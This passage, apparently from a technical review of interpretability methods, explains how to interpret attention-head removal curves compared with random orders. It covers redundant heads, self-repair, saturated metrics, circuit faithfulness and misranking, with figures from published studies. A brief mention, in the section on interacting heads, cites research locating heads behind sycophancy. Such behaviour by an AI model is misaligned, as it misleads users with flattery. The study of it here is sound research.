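The strong reading would be right if a model's heads all had equal, additive effects, since every removal order would then give the same line. Some behaviours do seem to involve a large share of a model's heads. When Nam and colleagues learned masks for four Llama 3 models, 52.6% of heads counted as helpful for maths problems, compared with 25.6% for grammar tasks. But helpful heads can still differ greatly in how much they help, so these figures don't show that their effects are equal.

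The random curves provide a test that needs no ranking. If the heads have equal, additive effects, the random curves should almost coincide. If one of 144 heads accounts for 10% of the behaviour and the others share the rest equally, about half of the random orders will have removed that head after 72 steps, and the curves will have a standard deviation of about 0.047 at that point. A ranked curve in the middle of a wide band is therefore evidence against the strong reading, because the choice of heads matters and this ranking chose no better than chance. A narrow band fits the strong reading, provided the metric is not saturated.

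Other explanations for a lack of separation are at least as common a worry, and several can apply at once:

| Explanation | Sign on the plot | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The score is uninformative | Random curves scatter widely, with the ranked curve among them | Rank the heads by a different kind of score |
| Heads can replace one another | Random curves stay high and drop late | Remove heads in groups, or rescore them after each removal |
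| The metric is at its floor or ceiling | All the curves run together along the bottom or top | Replot with the logit difference or log-probability |
| Ablation damage swamps the task effect | All the curves collapse within a few removals | Change the ablation method, and measure performance on unrelated text |
| There are too few shuffles or prompts | The band is jagged and the interval for the gap is wide | Add more of both |
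| Heads are the wrong unit | Removing every head may barely lower the raw score; otherwise there may be no sign | Remove MLPs, heads at single positions, or directions within heads |

### Scores that miss the heads that matter

The curves for the EEG-based ranking in Llama-3.1-70B did not separate on a task where those for another ranking separated clearly, so the score was at fault. Scores based on descriptive features of a head, such as where it attends or how large its weights are, seem especially likely to fail this way.

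In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue on theoretical grounds against judging parts of a network in isolation. They studied small transformers that generate correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]". They prove that a two-layer model can do this with completely uniform attention, although the natural method of tracking open brackets might suggest a head that attends to the last unclosed one. They also trained two-layer models to at least 97% accuracy and found that attention patterns varied widely between random starting points. On their measure of variation, the trained models scored 2.20 to 2.27, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

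They also prove that setting some weights to zero in a large enough transformer with random weights will, with high probability, turn it into a close approximation of any given smaller transformer. Two smaller transformers that do different things can therefore come from the same large one. Any one weight matrix, chosen in advance, can end up identical in both, so inspecting that matrix would not distinguish them.

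The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them. It also concerns inspection, whereas an ablation runs the whole network. Wen and colleagues write that their results do not contradict circuit-level research. For removal curves, the argument therefore applies to the ranking. If a ranking based on attention patterns or weights fails to separate the curves, that is weak evidence that the behaviour is spread out.

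*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a case in which the curves did not separate, and draws something close to the strong conclusion. The model was Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in 30 million cells. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links between genes. The task was to predict which genes change when experimenters suppress one gene, scored by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

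| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

Removing random heads caused a significant drop, but removing the top-ranked heads never did. A second ranking gave the same result, and so did making the top heads' attention uniform instead of removing them. Kendiukhov also checked that the interventions had changed the model's internal activations, which is good practice because it catches ablation code that fails to remove anything. He concludes that the signal is probably distributed across the entire network.

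A simpler explanation is that many of the removed heads could not have affected the measurement. The intact score of 0.704 matches the one Kendiukhov reports for predictions from the attention in layer 13, which suggests that the ablation tests also used that layer. Removing a later component cannot change attention the model has already computed. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704, and so did removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. The heads that best matched the database were concentrated in late layers, whereas random heads come from the whole model, which could explain why random removal did more damage. If this inference is right, the flat curve provides very little evidence about localisation.

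The layer at which the effect was measured also mattered in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which tested how well models represent the intended meaning of ambiguous words. In a 410-million-parameter model, removing the target heads had its clearest effect in the first twelve layers. In the final layers, the effect could be distinguished from that of removing baseline heads at only one stage of training. Later layers may have compensated for the loss.

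### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose a model has ten heads and can do a task as long as it still has either A or B. Removing any one head changes nothing, so every head scores 0 when removed alone and the ranking is arbitrary. After five removals in random order, both A and B are gone in 56 of the 252 possible sets of five, so the model keeps 78% of the behaviour on average. The ranked curve will probably look like one of the random ones. But removing A and B together takes the behaviour to zero, so the behaviour depends on two of the ten heads and the strong reading is false.

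Testing every pair would find A and B. That takes 45 evaluations in the ten-head model, but 10,296 in GPT-2 small and over 13 million in Llama-3.1-70B. Rescoring the remaining heads after each removal takes about as many evaluations if it continues until no heads are left, but it also works for larger groups of interchangeable heads, which pair testing would miss. In the ten-head model, once A happens to be removed, B's score jumps from 0 to 1, so B is removed next. With this method, the behaviour collapses after 4.7 removals on average, compared with 7.3 in a random order.

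Scoring heads by restoring them one at a time also works here. A and B each score 1 and the other eight score 0, so removing heads in this order causes a collapse at the second step.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalise this by sorting the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. An OR gate works if any of its inputs is present, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums their effects. Searches that remove connections can fully recover AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, while searches that restore connections can fully recover OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates. When a removal search estimates effects from gradients, it misses OR gates entirely, which is a serious weakness for gradient-based rankings.

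Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They assign connections that only the removal search finds to AND gates, connections that only the restoring search finds to OR gates, and connections that both find to ADDER gates. The searches need comparable thresholds, or some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group. In the language models the team examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

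Learned masks can also reveal redundancy, since they may keep A in one run and B in the next. For maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, Nam and colleagues found that 75.0% of heads helped in at least one of ten runs and 25.3% in every run, a much smaller contrast than for the grammar tasks. They conclude that the models contain several circuits with little overlap, each sufficient for the task.

Random sampling is a poor way to search for groups of heads that matter together. Wang and colleagues tested whether their Mary circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, both should lose about the same amount of margin. The two margins stayed close when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built up a subset one head at a time, found subsets for which the margins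 differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's margin.

### A check from both directions

Removing heads in both directions can reveal whether their effects add up. After the top $k$ heads have gone in one direction, and the bottom $N-k$ in the other, the heads left in one run are exactly the heads missing from the other. If effects add, the two runs share the behaviour between them:

$$P_{\text{top first}}(k) + P_{\text{bottom first}}(N-k) = 1.$$

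If the score is scaled to be 0 with every head removed and 1 for the intact model, summing over all $k$ shows that the areas under the two curves also add up to 1, whatever the order.

When A and B are not additive, the sum of the two areas depends on the number of places $d$ between the two heads in the order. The sum is $1 + d/10$ when either head is enough and $1 - d/10$ when the task needs both. A correct ranking puts the heads next to each other, so $d = 1$. In a random order, $d$ averages 11/3.

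| How A and B combine | Ranked area | Reversed area | Sum with the correct ranking | Average sum in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| Each contributes half | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The task needs both | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The check is therefore most sensitive when the ranking has failed. With 144 heads, two of them interchangeable, the areas under the ranked and reverse curves would sum to only 1.007 if the ranking were correct, which is too close to 1 to notice. The same sum for a random order and its reverse would average 1.34. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so researchers can estimate this average by doubling the mean area under the random curves.

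A sum well above 1 suggests redundancy, but a metric with a threshold can produce the same result. In the earlier example of eight equal heads, the areas sum to exactly 1 for the logit difference but to 1.88 for accuracy, because accuracy stays at 100% until the last removal. A sum of 1 does not prove that the heads' effects are additive. If half of a behaviour comes from a pair of interchangeable heads and half from a pair that must work together, the deviations cancel on average.

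For a suspected pair, a more direct measure compares the joint damage with the separate damages:

$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B),$$

where $D$ is the loss from removing the heads in brackets. It is 1 when either head is enough, 0 when effects add, and −1 when the task needs both. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) made this kind of comparison for heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and identified three heads as mutually substitutable backups.

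*The Communication Map of a Transformer* found the opposite sign in four models. It separately removed five heads that continue repeated text, the rest of the larger group they belonged to, and the whole group. The first two losses added up to well over the third. Both the five heads and the rest may have been necessary, or either removal alone may have done most of the damage the metric could register.

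### How models compensate for removed heads

In real models, ablation can hide a head's importance because other heads take over its function, as happened in GPT-2 small when the Name Mover Heads were removed. Wang and colleagues identified the eight heads with the most direct influence after that removal and called them backups. Four behaved much like Name Movers even in the intact model, while the others behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and could therefore lead it to develop redundant heads.

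McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts and ablated one whole attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs normally lower the leading answer's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it does little.

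Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token (its direct effect) with how much that score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

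Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before computing its output, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes the running total 2% smaller, the division scales up what remains by about 2%, and the score falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of this rescaling at roughly 30%, but they mean this more as an indication of its importance than as a precise figure.

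Apparent repair can also come from a later component that normally cancels part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the total changes by only 0.3. The later component can also be an attention head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary task to the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which suppress names that earlier heads have promoted and have less to suppress when the Name Movers are removed.

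More recent work suggests that this kind of cancelling is widespread. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse the output of the layer just before them. When they deleted a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output could change to point in the same direction as the missing contribution. They caution that this change may come from some other self-repair mechanism. They did not find the layer-by-layer reversal in GPT-2, so results from that much-studied model may be a poor guide to how other models respond to removal.

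Self-repair does not always hide localisation. If it reduced every head's effect by 70%, the ranking would stay the same. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large reduction would usually leave them at the top. Uneven repair is a bigger problem, because a head with a perfect backup would drop to the bottom of the ranking. Cumulative removal helps because it eventually removes the backups too, but the ranked curve may show little damage until then.

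### Metrics, ablation damage and small samples

A thresholded metric can make heads look redundant when their effects simply add up. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, it removed 21 heads that promote the learned answer. For 85.5% of the predictions that this changed, removing any single head was not enough to change the prediction. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

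The paper describes the 85.5% as a measure of redundancy. But removing individual heads lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7, even where the prediction stayed the same. This would also happen if the heads' effects simply added up and the answer changed only when the margin crossed zero. A removal curve based on the margin would distinguish the two explanations better than one based on changed answers.

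Ablation can also hide a gap between the curves by reducing performance to near its minimum in every removal order. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes GPT-Neo's residual stream as fragile, with 43% of its variance in a single dimension, so removing almost any set of heads could severely damage that model's performance. A gentler ablation method might make a gap easier to see, but its effects can also be too small to distinguish groups of heads, as they were with mean ablation in the pilot test by Park and colleagues.

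The curves can also fail to separate because the control overlaps with the group under test. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. The group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so the layer-matched control had to share 222 heads with it. Removing the group destroyed 97.1% of the model's advantage on repeated text, and removing this control destroyed 90.5%. A control of the same size drawn only from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%. This second control was not matched by layer, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference, but the 90.5% clearly does not measure the effect of removing unrelated heads.

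When samples are small, a useful ranking can easily fall inside the band. If a ranking does more damage than 90% of all random orders, there is still a 41% chance that at least one of five shuffles does more damage than the ranking. A band that shows the full range of those five shuffles would then seem to include the ranked curve. With few prompts, the curves also move together or apart by chance, so a claim of no gap needs an interval that fits inside a margin.

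### When heads are the wrong unit

A behaviour can depend on a small part of a model without depending on a small set of heads. The MLPs are the clearest alternative, since GPT-2 small cannot do the Mary task without its later ones. A head-removal curve would have the same shape even if a single MLP did most of the remaining computation. Removing MLPs in ranked and random orders directly tests whether the behaviour depends on only a few of them.

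The relevant unit may also be a head at one position in the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) shows that summing scores across positions can misrank components. If a component scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is 0 and it ranks near the bottom. A component with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

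They measured both errors for connections in GPT-2 small on the Mary task. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while using different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. The second error changed 17.5% of the top 1%. On another task, completing a range of years, scoring each position separately gave circuits that were about as faithful with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

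These figures are for connections, but whole-head removal has the same weakness. A head that helps at "to" and hurts at the second "John" may have almost no net effect when researchers remove it everywhere. Removing it at one position at a time would reveal both effects. To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues label parts of the text by role, such as the subject of the sentence, and combine scores by role instead of token number.

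The relevant unit may also be smaller than a head. A head's output is a vector that can carry several signals, each in a different direction. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how layers respond to the strongest directions in the previous layer's output. Where they saw the reversal, the responses clustered around −1, which cancels a direction completely, and around 0.5, which strengthens it. If a head's output similarly mixes helpful and unhelpful directions, removing the whole head could change little even if one direction matters a great deal. Ablating directions separately would test this, although there are many more ways to choose a direction than a head.

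### Checks to make before writing "not localised"

The cheapest checks come first, because a failure at any of them can make the later ones pointless.

1. Confirm that the code removes the intended heads, and that the measurement comes from a later point in the network than those heads.
2. Compare the intact score with the score after removing every head. If the difference is small, heads may be the wrong unit, or the metric may be too close to a limit.
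3. Replot the curves with the logit difference or log-probability, and check that they are not all at the floor or ceiling.
4. Run enough shuffles and prompts to put an interval on the largest gap, and check that it fits inside a margin chosen beforehand.
5. Look at the individual random curves. If they scatter widely, the choice of heads matters, and the strong reading is already in trouble.
6. Add the areas under the ranked and reversed curves, and double the average area under the random ones. Investigate redundancy if either result is well above 1.
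7. Repeat the comparison with another ablation method, and measure how much each method damages performance on unrelated text.
8. Try rankings that work in different ways, including one from direct ablation, one from restoring heads and one that rescores after each removal. Use new prompts for the final curves.
9. Search for groups of heads that do unusual damage together, starting with heads that have similar attention patterns or that become more active after others are removed.
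10. Repeat the test with MLPs and with heads at single positions, and with directions within heads if there is a good way to choose them.
11. State the claim with its limits, for example: "None of four rankings, and no group found by a greedy search, did more damage than random removal by over 0.05 at any size, under mean or resample ablation."

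## What it means when the curves do separate

When a ranked curve leaves the random band, the ranking contains some information about which heads the behaviour depends on, under that metric and ablation method. But a poor ranking can also beat random order, so this isn't enough to show that the ranking has found the heads that matter. The patching order and the EEG-based order that Pinier and colleagues tested both beat random removal on average, yet the two scores were almost uncorrelated, and the patching order's largest gap was more than three times as wide.

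The curves can separate even when a score misses most of the heads that matter. Suppose ten of a model's 144 heads each contribute a tenth of a behaviour and the rest contribute nothing. A score ranks four of the ten first and leaves the other 140 heads in random order. The area under its most-important-first curve averages 0.31, compared with 0.50 for random orders and 0.03 for a perfect ranking. The areas for random orders have a standard deviation of 0.09, so this score would usually pass the rank test at the 5% level.

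### Seventy-five circuits that all beat random sets

A circuit can beat every random set and still be one of many that would work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them, with three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions. For every model and set of prompts, the researchers ran ACDC, a search that removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. This gave 75 circuits.

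All 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets with the same number of connections. The rank formula gives each circuit a $p$-value of 1/101, the lowest possible with 100 random sets. The circuits also passed harder checks. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the intact model's accuracy on its own, and removing any of the 75 reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less.

The random sets were a weak baseline because the researchers picked connections from anywhere in the model without requiring them to join up. A random 3% of the connections may contain hardly any complete paths from the prompt to the answer.

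If each model had a single circuit for copying, repeated searches should find roughly the same connections. In the larger models they often did not:

| Model | Connections kept | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy of shared core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
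| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

Overlap is again the share of connections in either circuit that appear in both. The shared core contains the connections that the search selected in all five conditions. The last column gives the core's accuracy as a share of the full circuit's. Most of the disagreement also appeared between searches on the same kind of words, so word frequency explained little of it.

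These differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. When the researchers tested a circuit on another set of prompts from the same condition, it kept 99% to 102% of its usual accuracy. The connections that appeared in only one condition gave 0% accuracy by themselves. Adding them to the shared core raised accuracy on their own condition by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, and the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The selected connections were therefore useful, but others could replace them.

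A transfer test like this could be too weak to detect different mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring recall of a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Their circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

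It remains unclear whether the Pythia models contain several independent copying routes or whether the search trims one redundant route in different ways. More direct evidence supports the second explanation.

Two circuits with different wiring can give the same head-removal curve, because keeping a whole head also keeps all of its outgoing connections. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 points.

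### Comparing circuits with an ideal

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits against three strict standards. An ideal circuit should do better than the intact model about as often as it does worse. Knocking it out should leave performance unrelated to the intact model's, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits in models compiled from known programs met all three standards. The four that researchers had found in trained models did not:

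| Circuit | Prompts on which it beat the intact model | Passed the knockout test | Passed the test for unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary task | 24% | No | No |
| Completing a range of years | 7% | No | No |
| Python documentation | 10% | No | Yes |
| Continuing repeated text | 3% | Yes | Yes |

For the last column, Shi and colleagues estimated how much a useless connection appears to matter by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the path's connections and recording the change. They did this up to 10,000 times per circuit. A real connection counts as unnecessary if removing it does not cause a clearly larger change than these. About half of the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the Mary circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. The result for the Python circuit is uncertain because the paper's appendix counts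 more than half of that circuit's connections as unnecessary, which contradicts the main table.

All four circuits nevertheless beat random ones. Shi and colleagues made this a harder test by building the random circuits, 100 at each size, from complete paths between input and output. The Mary and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the model's size, and the other two beat random circuits 30% of its size.

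The 90% figure partly reflects the size of the circuits. A random 130 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads will include all 26 heads of the Mary circuit only about 5% of the time, but any given five heads about 60% of the time. A large circuit can therefore outperform even very large random sets, because those sets nearly always lack some part of it. Shi and colleagues compare the probability that a random circuit is as faithful as the candidate with the probability that it contains the candidate. The two probabilities should match if the candidate is the only way to do the task. They came closer to matching for the repeated-text circuit than for the Python one.

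Knockout tests gave less consistent results. Knocking out the Python circuit did more damage than knocking out random circuits drawn from outside it, but not more than knocking out random circuits of the same size drawn from the whole model. For the Mary and year tasks, replacing the entire model's activations with those from another prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This is probably because replacing everything produces the model's normal output on the other prompt, while replacing part of the model mixes signals from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

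### How far the best methods are from random

On the MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, a method can easily beat random scores without being among the best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of integrated gradients had the best average performance in the original benchmark. In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which used the same benchmark, the entry that combined gradient scores with learned masks did better than integrated gradients alone on the Mary task in both GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5.

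The areas under the faithfulness curve in Edin and colleagues' comparison, listed earlier, differ as follows on that task:

| Difference in area | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best method minus random | 2.05 | 1.74 |
| Best method minus second best | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Lowest-scoring method minus random | 0.72 | −0.02 |

In GPT-2, every method beat random scores by a wide margin, even learned masks, whose area was less than half that of the best method. The leading methods differed from each other by far less. In Qwen-2.5, attribution patching had a negative value, so a method can sometimes fail to beat even random scores.

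### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Once several circuits have beaten random sets, researchers usually keep the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms*, tested how often this picks the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between its output and the intact model's. They then counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model (or, for the year task, a valid year) on another 100 prompts. A pair is misranked if the more faithful circuit does worse on the second set.

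They made some of the pairs by editing known circuits, replacing anything from one component to 75% of them with components from outside. The rest came from four search methods, each run with 30 random seeds on 14 tasks. Ten of these tasks use small models with known circuits. On the four that use ordinary pretrained models, including the Mary task, the shares of misranked pairs were:

| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss, resample ablation |
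|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Learned masks | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows how much worse the preferred circuit did on the new prompts when the pair was misranked. A coin flip would misrank about half the pairs, so faithfulness is informative, at least under resampling. The losses under resampling are also small, at one or two answers in a hundred, and many of the misranked pairs may be close to ties. Among the edited circuits for the same four tasks, the preferred circuit did at least five points worse in 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling.

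Zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the edited pairs on the year task, compared with 4.4% under resampling, and the preferred circuit did 25.5 points worse on average. However, the test on new prompts always used resampling. Some of the extra errors may therefore show only that the two ablation methods give different results, since neither runs the circuit under the intact model's normal conditions.

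Geng and colleagues think the cause is that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it. A circuit can then score well because it copes with the replacement values. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, which reversed the ranking in 96 cases. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made reversals easier to find, but each reversal also had to hold on new prompts.

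For removal curves, this is mainly a problem when comparing rankings. A good ranking often differs from random order by tens of points, but a ranking that leads another by one or two points could easily be the worse of the two.

### Why single-prompt curves rise and fall

Curves for single prompts are even less reliable for close comparisons. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports unfaithfulness, $U = |1 - f|$, where 0 is best, for a prompt on which GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs. A circuit with 31 connections scored 0.267, but larger circuits for the same prompt reached about 80.

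Coincidence explains part of this. A small circuit can work quite differently from the model and still give nearly the same output on one prompt. Adding connections may make the circuit more like the model in general but move its output further from the model's on that prompt. Such coincidences tend to average out over many prompts.

The extreme values come mostly from small denominators, which make any normalised score unstable. The denominator is the change in the intact model's output between the original prompt and an altered one. Prompts where this change was smallest tended to have the worst unfaithfulness scores, although the raw gaps between circuit and model on those prompts were generally smaller.

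The researchers also found that when the model responds weakly to a prompt, the most important connections contribute much less than usual, while the contributions of minor ones shrink less. A circuit of fixed size therefore leaves out a larger share of the total contribution.

To make single-prompt curves easier to read, they take the worst value at the current size or any larger one:

$$\bar{U}(m) = \max_{\hat{m} \ge m} U(\hat{m}),$$

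where $m$ is the number of connections. This curve can never rise as the circuit grows. It also hides real rises, such as those that come from adding a Negative Name Mover Head, so it should supplement the ordinary curve averaged over prompts.

### Comparisons stronger than random order

The most informative comparison is with the best other ranking available, tested with the same ablation method, prompts and sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes such a comparison on the copying task. In the four larger Pythia models, circuits from ACDC averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, while circuits of the same size from integrated gradients averaged 2% to 15%. Integrated gradients had led the MIB benchmark on average, so it is worth trying several rankings, because the strongest on one task can be weak on another. The paper notes that scoring connections separately can select ones that do not join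 up. This should be less of a problem for whole heads, which keep all their connections.

A ranking can also be compared with partly random versions of itself. We could adapt Geng and colleagues' edits to heads by swapping some of the top ten for random heads from outside and measuring how much less damage removing the new set does. In the made-up model from the start of this section, removing the top ten heads reduces the behaviour by 43% on average, compared with 7% for ten random heads. Swapping the lower six for random heads would make no difference on average, because the score placed only the first four correctly. The large gap between 43% and 7% is therefore not good evidence for the whole set.

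The replacement heads should come from the same layers as the heads they replace. Otherwise, a drop in damage may only mean that the new heads are in less important layers. Matching the layers can change the baseline a lot, as the GPT-Neo result showed.

The circuit should also be tested on new prompts that include new kinds of sentence as well as new words. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a separate circuit for each prompt in the verb task, and these circuits fell into two groups, divided by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The paper argues that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can take endless forms. Low overlap is weak evidence for this, since the Pythia circuits also differed a lot and still worked on each other's prompts.

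A transfer failure is better evidence. In one example, GPT-2 small gave the right verb forms 12 points more probability than the wrong ones on a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent". With the prompt's own circuit, the right forms were 7 points ahead. With a circuit found on a sentence about senators watching television, the wrong forms were 22 points ahead. This is one pair of prompts, and circuits found on a single prompt are noisy, so the example doesn't show how common such failures are.

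The equivalent test for a head-removal curve is to draw all the curves, including the rival's, on templates not used for scoring. If the ranking beats random order only on the scoring templates, its top heads matter for those sentences, and the claim should be limited to them.
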